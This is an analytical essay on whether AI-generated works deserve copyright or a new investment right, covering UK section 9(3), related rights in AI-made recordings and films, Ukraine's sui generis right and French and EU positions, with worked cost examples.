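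### Weather maps and expert systems

The government did not at first think computer output needed a special rule. *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) describes a 1986 white paper that considered three possible authors: the programmer, the person who supplied the data and the person who ran the computer. The white paper concluded that the lack of a rule caused no practical problems. Courts could look for whoever had contributed the essential skill and labour, and if nobody had, there was nothing to protect.

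Two years later Parliament enacted a rule anyway. *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (Ong, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the software and computing industries, which warned that investors would stay away if competitors could freely copy what computers produced. Lord Young of Graffham, the trade secretary, told the House of Lords in November 1987 that the bill was the first copyright legislation in the world to address artificial intelligence specifically. The best-known statement of the rule's purpose is that it would "allow investment in artificial intelligence systems, in the future, to be made with confidence". *Copyright in works created by artificial intelligence between creativity and investments* (Bonadio, McDonagh and Dinev, 2023) attributes this statement to the Earl of Stockton, though people sometimes credit it to Lord Young.

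The UK Government says the rule was also meant for statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The incentive argument works quite well for these. Suppose a forecasting company in 1988 spent £500,000 a year on a computer and weather readings, and sold the maps to newspapers. A rival who copied each map from the first morning paper would have avoided nearly all that cost and could have undercut the company.

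The government now thinks this rationale may be out of date, because computers can generate works cheaply and in large quantities. It adds that the database right, which Britain adopted in the 1990s, probably covers compilations of weather data. That seems right for readings from weather stations, but less certain for forecasts. Since the horseracing ruling of 2004, the right has rewarded investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data. A forecaster's computer calculates tomorrow's temperatures, so a court might decide that the forecaster had created the data and that the cost of the computer did not count.

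### Original, but with no author

An authorial work must be original, which now means that it must reflect its author's creative choices. But section 9(3) applies only when a work has no human author. If a person made the creative choices, that person is the author and the section doesn't apply. If nobody made any, the work doesn't seem to be original, so there would be no copyright to own.

The government accepts that this looks like a contradiction, but doubts that a court would hold that the rule can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. Goold argues that the contradiction dates from 1988, because the old skill-and-labour test also assumed a human being. But the change in the test has made the contradiction harder to ignore, because a judge in 1988 could have counted the programmer's labour, and labour alone no longer makes a work original.

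One solution would be to treat a computer-generated work as original if the computer did not copy it. Goold objects that the Act already uses "not copied" as the condition for recordings and page layouts, which need not be original, so "original" cannot mean "not copied".

Another approach is to treat section 9(3) as an exception to the originality requirement. Ong takes roughly this view, describing the rule as a fallback under which the law presumes originality once a court fails to find a human author. This would at least give the rule some effect. But the section refers to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and Parliament did not add a new kind of work to the list in section 1. Goold also finds nothing in the Act to suggest that Parliament was creating a related right outside copyright.

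A court could instead judge the output as if a person had made it. Bonadio and colleagues discuss several proposals for this kind of objective test. They think a court in Shenzhen, China, used one when it protected news articles written by an AI system. They say EU law would have to change fundamentally to allow such a test. British courts would face the same obstacle because they still apply the EU test.

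The objective test would also favour the wrong works. A chatbot's poem that cost a penny to generate would pass easily, but a weather map that needed an expensive computer might not. The map's contents follow from the data, so it might not be original even if a person had drawn it by hand.

Goold concludes that the rule is redundant if it requires originality and unjustified if it does not, because nobody has shown that the market supplies too few unoriginal computer-generated works. He suggests that Britain consider abolishing it. His argument that the rule is unjustified without an originality requirement is less convincing for the weather maps of 1988 than for today's pictures and poems.

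### Who arranged the game of pool

The main ruling on section 9(3) is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, which the High Court decided in 2006. Nova made Pocket Money, an arcade pool game, and claimed that two rival games copied it. The judgment, on The National Archives website, explains how the program built each picture on the screen. A designer, Mr Jones, had drawn the table, balls and cue, and the computer stored drawings of the cue at many angles. When the player turned a knob, the program chose the right drawing and laid it over the table.

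Mr Justice Kitchin held that each of these frames was an artistic work, made either by Jones or by his program. If the program had made it, Jones was still the author under section 9(3), because he had devised the game's look and the rules for assembling each frame, and had written the program. The player had not contributed any artistic skill or labour or made the necessary arrangements; in the judge's words, "All he has done is to play the game." Nova still lost because its rivals had taken only general ideas.

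Goold thinks the judge, Kitchin, treated making the arrangements as the same thing as contributing artistic skill and labour, which would tie section 9(3) to the originality test. But Kitchin considered the two separately when he rejected the player's contribution. He did not need to explain how they were related, because Jones had done both. He also did not explain how a frame with no human author could be original.

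The person who wants a picture from an image generator usually did not build the generator. DLA Piper's *Public Domain Day 2026* infers from *Nova* that a court would probably treat the developer rather than the user as the author, depending on the arrangements between them. The UK Government, however, expects that the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt.

The government's view seems better. Jones drew the cue and decided how it would move, but the developer of an image generator did not plan a heron on a pier. The pool player produced pictures only as a by-product of trying to pot balls, whereas the designer wanted a picture and asked for one. The comparison with recordings also favours her, since the producer is the person who organises the session, not the company that made the microphones. And the developer already earns money by charging for the system.

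Courts have had little reason to settle the question. In *THJ v Sheridan*, the case about the options trader's charts, both sides relied on section 9(3), but the Court of Appeal found a human author and so did not have to interpret it. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* argues that judges have been so willing to give ordinary copyright to highly automated output that the special rule covers less and less.

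### Seventy-eight per cent against

From December 2024 to February 2025, the government consulted on whether to keep section 9(3) as it was, clarify it or remove it. It said it would prefer to remove it unless it received enough evidence that the rule did some good.

The wider consultation on copyright and AI drew 11,520 responses, but fewer than half dealt with computer-generated works. Of those who answered the questions on these works in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the current protection. Most responses to the consultation reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many were copied or adapted from template letters, so the 78% figure does not measure public opinion.

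Many respondents feared that protected machine-made works would flood the market and devalue human art, and expected that removing the copyright would reduce the competition, but it might increase it. Companies would have less reason to generate pictures for sale, but anyone could copy the existing ones for free, and a café owner decorating a wall may well prefer a free picture to an illustrator's. Goold replies that, on the incentive theory, cheap competition is no loss to society, because there is no market failure to correct if computers can satisfy demand without exclusive rights. This assumes that buyers find the machine-made work as good as what it replaces.

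Only 34% of respondents answered a question about how removing the rule would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those, or about 14% of all respondents, expected a minor or significant negative effect. The most common comment from those expecting a negative effect was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Some of that confusion already existed, since the most popular suggestion for reform was to protect AI-assisted works but not wholly AI-generated ones, which, as the government points out, is essentially what removal would achieve.

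Some people wanted to extend the rule. In a *Submission* (2025) to the consultation, the copyright scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argued that Parliament should amend section 9(3) to cover generative AI directly, because such systems are more than tools but not fully creative. Other respondents proposed a short investment right, or a share for creators in works generated by systems trained on their material.

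Very few people offered evidence that they used the protection. One creative technology company warned that removing it could disrupt markets if AI-generated content made up 20 to 30% of output in fields such as gaming or publishing. The government called such figures speculative and noted that this one might include AI-assisted works, which would keep their copyright. AI companies showed little interest in the rule. OpenAI said removing the rule would not affect it because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs".

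### Five pence a picture

The government's main economic argument for removing the rule is that AI-generated works have a low marginal cost. That does not justify removal by itself, since one more download of a band's album also costs almost nothing and the band still needs copyright. But AI has also lowered the cost of creating each new work. If someone pays £20 a month for an image generator and makes 400 pictures in a month, each picture costs 5p. A rival who copies one saves 5p, and could have made something similar for the same price.

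Developers still spend a great deal on building AI systems, but a rival who copies a picture does not get the system that made it. Bonadio and colleagues note that copyright, and sometimes patents, can protect the programs themselves, which may be incentive enough. The government also observes that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without a special rule for computer-generated works. This shows that a large AI industry can develop without such a rule, but the rule may still have some effect, since both countries have many other advantages.

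The argument is weaker when generating works takes little effort but choosing among them takes a lot. Suppose someone generates 5,000 tunes and spends three weeks listening to them to find one worth releasing. A rival who copies that tune avoids the three weeks of listening. Section 9(3) does not distinguish this person from someone who released the first tune the machine produced.

In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection in the absence of evidence that it still has value, and to keep monitoring its use in the meantime. Machine-made text and pictures with no human author would lose their copyright, but the separate rights in recordings and films could still protect AI-generated music and video.

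The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* still contained section 9(3) in June 2026. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, asked the minister Ian Murray who was responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of government departments. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked about digital replicas, the labelling of AI content and licensing. She did not mention computer-generated works, and no one appears to consider repeal urgent.

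### Hong Kong keeps the rule

The British government names India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore as places with similar protection. Singapore probably doesn't belong on the list. Its Court of Appeal held in 2011, in a dispute over horse-racing tables, that an authorial work needs a human author, and Bonadio and colleagues leave Singapore out of their own list. Someone who types a prompt might fit India's test of who caused the work to be created more easily than the British wording.

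Bonadio and colleagues add Ireland and South Africa to the list of countries with such a rule. Ireland has the same problem as Britain, but more severely, because it is still in the EU and must follow new rulings on originality as well as the old ones. The South African text on acts.co.za explicitly applies the "arrangements necessary" rule to computer programs, and uses almost the same words to identify the makers of recordings and films.

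Hong Kong considered the same question at about the same time as Britain and decided to keep its rule, which closely follows section 9(3). In a July 2024 consultation paper, its government argued that the existing wording was broad enough to cover generative AI, that protection would encourage people to invest in making and distributing new works, and that users and AI companies could settle doubts about ownership by contract. The government confirmed the decision in February 2025.

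A contract can decide who owns a copyright, but it cannot make an unoriginal work original, so Hong Kong's courts may still have to deal with the contradiction. The two governments also placed the burden of proof on different sides. Britain asked for evidence that the rule did some good and received very little, while Hong Kong saw no sufficient reason to change a law that already offered protection. Courts in both places have hardly tested the rule, so whichever side has to produce evidence is likely to lose.

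## Machine-made content under existing investment rights

If Parliament repeals section 9(3), AI-generated text and images will mostly lose their protection, but the UK Government expects AI-generated music and video to keep theirs as recordings and films.

Suppose a publisher runs a gardening website through one company in Leeds and another in Amsterdam. An employee types five short requests into AI systems and publishes the results: a song about rain, a 20-second video of a storm over a vegetable patch, a picture of a greenhouse, a news article about a hosepipe ban, and a table estimating how much water each of 5,000 plants needs. Nobody edits them, so none has a human author. The report's table leaves out section 9(3), which may still protect the song's words and tune, the picture and the article in Britain.

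| Item | Right in Britain | Right in the EU | Likely owner | What a rival may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Copyright in the sound recording | Record producer's right | The publisher, unless the AI service's terms say otherwise | Perform and re-record the words and tune |
| Video | Copyright in the film | Film producer's right | The publisher, on the same condition | Make a similar video from scratch |
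| Picture | None | Probably none | Nobody | Copy it |
| Article | Page layout only | Perhaps the press publishers' right | The publisher | Retype it in Britain; print it or repeat its facts in the EU |
| Plant table | Probably none | Probably none | Nobody, unless the database right applies | Probably copy all of it |

### A song that nobody had heard

The 1988 Act protects "a recording of sounds". A microphone captures a sound that already exists, such as a blackbird's song, but a music generator calculates the numbers that describe a sound wave and saves them. Nobody hears anything until someone plays the file, so one could argue that there were no sounds to record.

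The Act's other definition avoids this problem for the song about rain. It covers a recording of a literary, dramatic or musical work from which someone can produce sounds reproducing that work, even if no one has made those sounds before. The machine's tune would have to be a "musical work", which the Act defines simply as a work consisting of music. A musical work must be original to have its own copyright, but apparently not to count as a musical work. Artificial birdsong could not fall under this second definition, because it contains no music or words. A recording of it is therefore among the most doubtful cases for protection, even though a recording of a real blackbird is one of the clearest.

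The treaties are easier to apply. *AI Music Outputs* (Bulayenko, Quintais and colleagues, 2022) examines how EU law treats machine-made music, starting from the treaty definitions of a phonogram, or sound recording. The Rome Convention covers the fixation of "sounds of a performance or of other sounds", and birdsong was one example of other sounds given at the conference that adopted it. A 1996 treaty from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, added the fixation of "a representation of sounds", which fits a file of calculated numbers well. Bulayenko and colleagues conclude that fixation is the only requirement, whether a person or an AI system made the sound. Klawonn (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Musik und das Urheberrecht*, reaches the same result under German law, which requires only audible material.

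A British court would probably also reject a rule that sounds must exist before anyone can record them. Musicians have made electronic records entirely in software for decades, and such a rule would cast doubt on the protection of those records too.

The requirement of fixation excludes some AI music. Some services, such as Endel's soundscapes and Brian Eno's "Reflection", generate music continuously and stream it without recording it. Bulayenko and colleagues point out that this produces no phonogram, so a café that plays such a stream doesn't owe the payment that record producers and performers normally share. The supplier can therefore undercut ordinary background music. On this reasoning, a café owner who recorded an hour of the stream might own the recording, as the first person to fix the sounds, though the service's terms could forbid recording. Six EU countries, including Austria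 and Sweden, extend broadcasters' rights to live streaming, and there those rights may cover the stream itself.

### The publisher, the AI company or the label

British law gives copyright in the recording to whoever made the arrangements necessary for it. The WIPO treaty defines the producer as whoever "takes the initiative and has the responsibility" for the first fixation. The employee typed the request at work, so under either test the employer has a better claim than the employee. But the company that runs the music generator or a record label that later releases the recording might also claim it.

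The publisher's claim looks the strongest, for much the same reasons that favour the person who typed the prompt under section 9(3). The publisher asked for the song, while the AI company supplied the equipment. A label that takes on the finished song has arranged only its release, so it would have to buy the right. If the label had commissioned the song and paid the publisher to generate it, the label might be the producer.

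Klawonn makes ownership depend heavily on where the file is stored. The user is the producer if the software saves the music on the user's computer, but the operator usually is if the service runs in a browser and keeps the music on its own servers. Klawonn's underlying test is who made the organisational and economic effort of recording, and storage is a poor guide to that. A band that hires a studio doesn't lose its rights in the album just because the studio owns the hard disk. Britain dropped a similar rule, based on who owned the tape, in 1988.

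A recent German case may encourage AI companies to claim more rights in their systems' output. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, sued the music generator Suno over six songs, and a Munich court largely upheld its claims on 31 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that GEMA prompted Suno with each song's lyrics, title and style, but nothing about its melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and repeated identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, the court held Suno rather than its users responsible for the infringing output because Suno's models had substantively determined it.

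The Munich court's finding about who caused the copying of protected songs does not establish that Suno is the producer of everything its users generate. A producer need not determine any of the notes. A company that hires a pianist and a studio owns the recording, even though the pianist decides how it sounds. Morrison Foerster expects the court's finding to be a focus of any appeal, so it may not last.

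There seems to be no reported ruling yet on who owns an AI-generated recording. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that GEMA's claim concerned the compositions, not the recordings. The Decoder's *German court says "It's AI" isn't enough to void copyright* describes another German dispute, over lyrics. A woman wrote a song's words and gave them to a producer, who used Suno for the music. Another artist then used much of her text in a song of her own. The court confirmed a temporary injunction, holding that the woman's words keep their copyright even if a machine made the music. A right in the recording would not have helped her, because the other artist had made a new recording.

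In practice, contracts settle many of these questions. Bulayenko and colleagues found that two services, AIVA and Boomy, explicitly claimed the related rights in users' generated music in their terms. Others, including SOUNDRAW, claimed all intellectual property in it. A service that owns the recordings can charge its users for commercial licences. The study found no significant legal problems over who owns AI-made phonograms. That should reassure users whose terms are clear, but the disagreement about storage suggests that users whose terms are unclear have less certainty.

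The song also has no performer. Pressing a button marked "generate" is not a performance in the sense of the treaties, so nobody has performers' rights in the vocal. This could affect who earns money when a café or shop plays the song. In several EU countries, performers and producers each get half of the payment for playing commercial recordings in public. If a recording has no performers, the producer may be able to keep the whole amount, earning twice as much from the same airtime while spending less on the recording. Bulayenko and colleagues warn that this could encourage producers to use AI where listeners are less likely to notice.

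### One greenhouse, still and moving

The video is a more straightforward case than the song. British law defines a film as a recording from which a moving image can be produced, and the video of the storm over the vegetable patch easily qualifies. Its term would be shorter than usual, because a film with no director, writer or composer is protected for only 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, says in its *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* that in the EU the person who prompts a video may benefit from the film producer's right.

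No equivalent right covers the picture of the greenhouse. British law treats even an ordinary photograph as an artistic work, which must be original. It also defines a photograph as a recording of light or other radiation, and an image generator has not recorded light from any greenhouse.

The publisher could get round this by asking for a two-second clip of the same greenhouse with one raindrop sliding down the glass. The clip is a film, and a rival infringes by copying a single frame. So the rival may copy the still picture freely but needs permission to copy an almost identical frame from the clip. Both cost a few pence to make, so the incentive argument can't explain the difference.

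Section 72 of Germany's Copyright Act narrows the gap for real photographs. It protects simple photographs that aren't creative enough for an author's copyright, such as many holiday snaps and product shots. The right lasts 50 years and also covers things made in a similar way to photographs. The generated greenhouse picture probably falls outside this right too, even if it looks exactly like a photograph, because the similarity has to lie in how someone made it and no camera was involved. If the employee had taken a dull photograph of a real greenhouse, the publisher could have stopped people in Germany from copying it.

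Richard Arnold, later the judge in the cricket-clips and options-charts cases, proposed something similar for Britain in 2005. *Chapter 2 Key debates*, an Oxford University Press resource for law students, summarises his proposal. Original photographic art would have an authorial right, but mere snaps would not. Every photograph, original or not, would have a neighbouring right in the fixation, which would protect only against reprographic copying. If a tourist took the standard picture of Big Ben from Westminster Bridge, a postcard company could not reproduce it without permission, but it could send its own photographer to take the same view from the same spot.

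This would give photographs both an authorial and an entrepreneurial right, as songs have, and Arnold also wanted an authorial right in the cinematographic content of films. The arrangement is sensible for pictures taken with a camera, but whether it would cover AI-generated stills depends on how the law defines a photograph. If the definition still required a recording of light, AI-generated clips would be protected but AI-generated stills would not. If it covered any fixed image, every machine-generated picture would be protected. Parliament could also remove the inconsistency by excluding wholly AI-generated clips from the film right.

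### The hosepipe ban and the 5,000 plants

Without section 9(3), anyone in Britain could copy the article's text. If the publisher printed it in a magazine, the right in the page layout would give very little protection, since a rival could retype the article and, after the Marks and Spencer ruling, perhaps even photocopy it. If the publisher had an AI voice read the article aloud, it would own the recording, but a rival could still transcribe the words.

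The Amsterdam company may have a better claim. Communia thinks an AI-generated publication could arguably qualify for the EU's press publishers' right. But the 2019 directive defines a press publication as a collection mainly of literary works of a journalistic kind. A machine-written article on a website written mostly by journalists would probably share in the site's protection. A website written entirely by a machine may contain no literary works in the EU sense, and so may not qualify. The right also covers only online uses, so a rival magazine could print the article.

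Only the database right, which might cover the plant table, has an investment test. The publisher would probably fail it, because it spent a few pounds at most and the AI system estimated the figures instead of collecting them. Estimating looks more like creating data than obtaining it, and the British Horseracing Board lost its case on that distinction. The publisher might pass if it then paid a botanist £6,000 to check all 5,000 entries against published research. That money could count as investment in verification, but a court might treat the checking as part of creating the data, as happened with the Board's checks on horses and jockeys.

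### Protection for five pence

Communia finds it "certainly problematic" that AI output can qualify for related rights, often without any meaningful investment. Hugenholtz had made a similar complaint about recordings in general. The example of the publisher's five requests supports this criticism. The requests all cost roughly the same, and their legal results differ mainly because Parliament and the EU created separate rights for separate industries, most of them before AI could generate songs on request.

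The best defence of the existing rights is that they restrict other people very little. If the song about rain cost 5p to generate, a rival who can't copy the file can spend 5p on another song about rain. Once section 9(3) is repealed, the rival can also have the same words and tune performed again, because nobody will own them. A café that only wants cheerful background music loses almost nothing.

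By the same reasoning, the right adds almost no incentive, since a publisher hardly needs decades of protection to invest 5p. The burden on others is not always small, either. A film-maker in 2060 who wants a song that people remember from 2026 needs that recording, and a musician in the EU may need permission to sample two recognisable seconds of it. Communia adds that an individual will find it nearly impossible to tell whether an AI output is protected, and that the owner, if there is one, may have no interest in exploiting it. When making a record meant hiring a studio, there were far fewer recordings to check, and someone had thought each one worth paying for.

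The recording right protects very little of the time spent choosing a tune, even for someone who takes three weeks to pick the best of 5,000, because a rival can write down the chosen tune and have a music generator perform it afresh for a few pence. Record companies could tolerate soundalikes partly because a rival had to pay for musicians and a studio.

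## Whether machine-made content needs a new investment right

Existing investment rights can cover a machine-made song but not a machine-made picture. A legislature could fill the gap with a sui generis right, as the EU did for databases. Ukraine has had such a right for machine-made content since January 2023, and scholars and consultation respondents have proposed others.

### Ukraine's 25-year right

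Article 33 of Ukraine's copyright law protects objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct involvement. The object must also differ "from existing similar objects" (translation in AIPPI's *Sui Generis*). The right begins when the program generates the object and lasts for 25 years from the following January. Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, explains that the owner gets all of an author's economic rights, including control over adaptations, but no moral rights. A person who generates a tune can therefore stop other musicians from playing it, which the right in a recording does not allow.

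The final version of the law has no investment test, so generating the object is enough for protection. When the law was still a draft, Mayidanyk argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right* that only the protection of substantial investment could justify such a right, and that the draft left unclear what would count as substantial.

This has odd results. Ukraine also has a database right, which lasts 15 years according to Petosevic's *Ukraine Adopts New Copyright Law*. A compiler who spends a year walking the streets to list 500 restaurants would get those 15 years, while someone who has a chatbot produce a different list in a minute would apparently get 25. Shtefan gives the example of a telephone directory, which anyone may copy if a person compiled it without much investment, but which qualifies for protection if an AI system generated it.

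The requirement that the object differ excludes very little. Shtefan asked an image generator for the Mona Lisa with white hair, and it also changed her hairstyle, nose and chin. The result differs from Leonardo's painting, so it may qualify, and the law doesn't define a minimum difference.

Ownership of the right is also unclear, because the law names both the holder of the rights in the program and the program's lawful user. The IPKat (2024) criticises this as ambiguous, while Shtefan calls it flexible because the program's licence can specify the owner. If the licence doesn't do so, the developer and the user can each claim the same picture.

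The right is also valid only if any protected works used in generating the object were used lawfully, and the IPKat takes this to include the works used to train the program. A person who types a prompt cannot prove that a developer lawfully used millions of pictures. The right might therefore protect almost nothing in court, despite its very broad scope.

No court seems to have had to decide this. Shtefan found no cases applying Article 33, and Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report no landmark copyright decisions on AI. In September 2024 Ukraine's intellectual property office announced that it had registered a collection called "Easter cards", a children's book and a poetry book, all with AI-generated images. But its registration procedure doesn't cover the new right, and the editor of "Easter cards" registered her rights in the collection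 as a whole. A country at war is a poor place to test a commercial right, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how the right would work elsewhere. Ukraine may not keep the right for long, since the IPKat expects that the country will have to amend the law before joining the EU.

### Shorter and narrower designs

Respondents to the British consultation on section 9(3) made more modest proposals. Some wanted to turn it into an entrepreneurial right, which the UK Government says would protect the fixation of a computer-generated work, much as the law protects a sound recording. Others wanted a shorter term, generally between two and ten years, because generating a work takes little effort. A legislature could combine the two.

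Bonadio and colleagues discuss a narrow, time-limited right with its own originality test. Shtefan reports that Bonadio and McDonagh earlier suggested a three-year term and protection only against literal copying. Shtefan would keep Ukraine's right but require registration, which would last five years and be renewable for another five. Each copy would carry a circled "A" to show that the content was made by a machine and that people were free to rework it.

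| Design | What the owner could stop | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's law | Copying, adaptation and the other uses an author controls | 25 years |
| Suggestions to the UK Government | Copying of the fixed output, as with a recording | 2 to 10 years |
| Bonadio and McDonagh | Literal copying | 3 years |
| Shtefan | Copying, but not reworking | 5 years, renewable once |

Shtefan favors a shorter term because generation has become so fast. In 2016 a team finished an 18-month project to produce one computer-generated portrait in the style of Rembrandt. Shtefan thinks a 25-year term would have been reasonable for that, but not for systems that can make hundreds of pictures a minute.

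The law professor Haochen Sun has also proposed a sui generis right for AI-generated works. Kucukali (2022), in *The Protection of AI-Generated Works under European Copyright Law*, prefers a neighbouring right supported by contracts and a registration system, partly because it avoids having to find an author.

### The user's interest

A Chinese judgment contains one of the clearest arguments for protecting the person who uses the machine. In *Feilin v Baidu* (2019), the law firm Feilin had used a legal database to produce a report with charts on film industry court cases, and a copy appeared on Baidu's platform. The Beijing Internet Court held that a report generated by the software could not be a work, because no natural person had created it. But it thought the user still had an interest worth protecting, because the developer had already been paid for the software, while the user needed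 a reason to use and spread the report. The user could not sign the report as author but could mark it to show an interest in it. Feilin won anyway, on the text its own people had written, so the court did not have to decide how far the user's interest extended.

The American lawyers Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman make a broader incentive argument in *Disrupting Creativity* (2023). They argue that protection would encourage people to develop and use creative machines, which would give the public more works. They want full copyright, with the machine named as the author and a person or company as the owner. Abbott also represented Stephen Thaler in the dispute over "A Recent Entrance to Paradise".

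Supporters also hope that a right for machine-made works would reduce false claims of human authorship. A publisher who admits that a machine wrote a novel may now get no protection, but may succeed in claiming full copyright by crediting an invented novelist. Shtefan uses this argument against terms of two or three years, which might be too short to encourage publishers to be honest.

The money an owner would lose by being honest depends on how long the work sells. If a novel's sales halve every year, a three-year right covers seven-eighths of all the copies it will ever sell, so the owner gains little by lying. If it earns the same amount every year, then at an interest rate of 5% the first three years are worth only about 14% of its total earnings, and the first 25 years about 70%. A right strong enough to keep the owners of long-selling works honest would have to be nearly as strong as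 copyright, and the public would pay for that protection on every honest work too.

Courts can also test a claim of authorship directly. According to the French report discussed below, a Frankfurt court in December 2025 rejected a challenge based only on an abstract probability that AI had been used. In April 2026 an appeal court in Düsseldorf refused protection to a claimant who had said nothing about his creative choices, and a publisher that had invented a novelist would struggle to describe any.

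### Washington, Strasbourg and Paris

Official bodies have mostly not been persuaded that a new right is needed. Communia notes that the US Copyright Office, in its 2025 report, opposed both widening copyright and creating a new sui generis right. Communia sees no evidence that people need more encouragement to use AI. It adds that a new right wouldn't make the law clearer, because someone would still have to work out whether each picture had copyright, the new right or neither.

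In its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament stated that content "fully generated by AI" that does not meet the criteria for copyright "should remain ineligible for copyright protection", and that its public domain status should "be clearly determined" (paragraph 25). The paragraph does not mention related rights or a new right, so read literally it would not affect the producer's right in an AI-generated recording. But it would be strange to declare a picture part of the public domain and then give someone an exclusive right in it, so the paragraph counts against a new right. The resolution asks the Commission and the member states to act, and is not itself law.

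France's advisory council on copyright, the CSPLA, has examined the question in more detail. It commissioned an inquiry that sent out 20 questions and received more than 30 answers. CEPIC, the association of picture agencies, suggested in *France : workshop on the copyrightability of AI output* that a sui generis right could protect the "investment" in some AI output. Picture agencies have more reason to want this than record companies, since no existing investment right clearly covers an AI-generated still image. The association COMMUNIA answered in its *Submission to the CSPLA questionnaire on AI-generated outputs* that a new right would shrink the public domain with no demonstrated benefit.

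The inquiry presented its results on 9 July 2026 in a report that expresses only its two authors' views. In *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l’intelligence artificielle*, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026) reject both a special copyright and a sui generis right. They conclude that wholly AI-generated content is in the public domain as soon as it is produced. They call Ukraine's law an isolated exception. The closest law they mention is a 2025 Arkansas statute that gives ownership of AI output to the person who supplied the input but does not specify how long the ownership lasts or what the owner may forbid.

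They also recommend that record and film producers' rights not cover machine-made content, although a literal reading of the law might allow it. In their view, those rights exist to pay people who bring human creations to market. The British government takes the opposite position.

On the economic question, they know of no study showing that the cost of generating content justifies protection, and they doubt that one could. They argue that if someone had put in enough effort for protection to seem necessary, the result would probably contain enough human input to qualify for ordinary copyright. That is a fair answer for someone who spends a month revising a picture, but not for a company that invests in advertising, which adds no human input to the content itself.

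### A book that costs £10

Suppose a publisher generates a novel for £10 and it sells exactly as well as the £24,000 novel in the earlier example. Each copy again brings in £8 more than it costs to make. The publisher sells 1,000 copies before rivals start reprinting the book, so it earns £8,000 and makes a profit of £7,990 without any exclusive right. Even if copiers arrived within an hour, two sales in that hour would cover the £10.

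With an exclusive right the publisher would sell 4,000 copies and make £31,990, which is £24,000 more than it would make without the right. But the book would have appeared anyway, so the public gets nothing in return for the extra money. It comes from 3,000 readers who pay £10 for a book they could otherwise have bought for about £2. Another 4,000 readers would have bought the book at the lower price and now go without, losing £16,000 in benefit.

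These figures probably exaggerate both the profit and the harm, because anyone can generate a competing novel for £10, just as anyone can replace the 5p song about rain.

### Ten generated novels

The publisher's position is quite different if it has to find out which novels people want to read. In the earlier example of the ten free manuscripts, the publisher spent £15,000 on each title and depended on a single hit. The figures hardly change if the publisher instead uses ten novels that cost £10 each to generate. The table assumes that the hit's sales halve every year under exclusive rights, and that the publisher earns nothing more from it once protection ends.

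| | No right | Two-year right | 25-year right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating ten novels | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Selection, production and marketing | £150,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Margin on nine titles | £36,000 | £36,000 | £36,000 |
| Margin on the hit | £40,000 | £120,000 | About £160,000 |
| Profit or loss | £74,100 loss | £5,900 profit | About £45,900 profit |

So a right can matter even when writing costs almost nothing. This is the best economic argument for protecting machine-made books, and the French inquiry doesn't really answer it. But the argument supports only a short right. Two years are enough in this example because most of the sales come early, and the publisher would do the same work without the other 23 years.

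A right that begins at generation is also poorly matched to this cost. Suppose the machine wrote 1,000 novels and the publisher chose ten. Under Ukraine's law the publisher, or the developer, could own the other 990 for 25 years after spending £10 on each, without showing them to anyone. Suppose a different publisher finds a neglected novel that a stranger generated for £10 and put on a website, spends £15,000 on it and makes it a success. That publisher would have no right unless it bought the stranger's.

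Copying would also be hard to prove. Two people who ask the same system for a short article about a hosepipe ban may get similar texts even though neither copied the other. Lichtman thought courts should stay out of disputes in which similarity is poor evidence of copying, and a right in every generated text would lead to many such disputes.

A better design would start the right at publication, cover only copying of the published text and require proof of substantial spending on selection and production. None of the proposals in the table of designs does this. People would argue over what counts as substantial, as they have with databases. It would also be hard to decide whether marketing should count, since a supermarket that advertises an unfamiliar fruit gets no exclusive right in return.

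Publishers can already solve part of the problem. If some of the £15,000 pays an editor to rewrite the novel's weak chapters, ordinary copyright protects the editor's creative contribution, and a rival would have to remove it before reprinting the book. A publisher that produces an audiobook also gets a right in the recording. A legislature should want evidence that these protections are not enough before creating an investment right, because such a right is difficult to withdraw, as the survival of the database right shows.

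### Paying for the machines

The incentive to build an AI system is a separate matter. Bonadio and colleagues think an explicit rule protecting computer-generated output will "almost certainly" encourage investment in AI. It could do so by raising what users will pay for a subscription. Suppose a subscriber makes 400 pictures a month, and owning the rights makes one of them worth £4 more. The subscriber might then pay up to £24 for a subscription that now costs £20, and the developer would have a little more money to spend on its next system.

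A new right in machine-made content would be a roundabout way to pay developers. The money would ultimately come from people who wanted to copy pictures, and most of it would go to the developer of the most popular system, whether or not that developer needed it. Developers can already charge for access. They can also rely on patents and on copyright in their software, and Communia points to trade secrets and unfair competition law as further protection.

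There is also no visible shortage of investment. Shtefan cites Stanford University figures that put investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 total, at a time when most countries gave the output no protection. Private investment in AI as a whole rose by 44.5% in 2024. These figures can't show what investors would have done if there had been a right, but they make it hard to argue that the lack of one was holding them back. Shtefan also found no collective campaign for such a right by AI developers or investors, whereas record companies and sports promoters sought protection for themselves in the past.

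Some owners might not want the right. Shtefan observes that a generated picture may reproduce part of someone else's work without the user knowing, and that someone who claims to own the picture may find it harder to avoid responsibility for the infringement.

### An illustrator for £2,000

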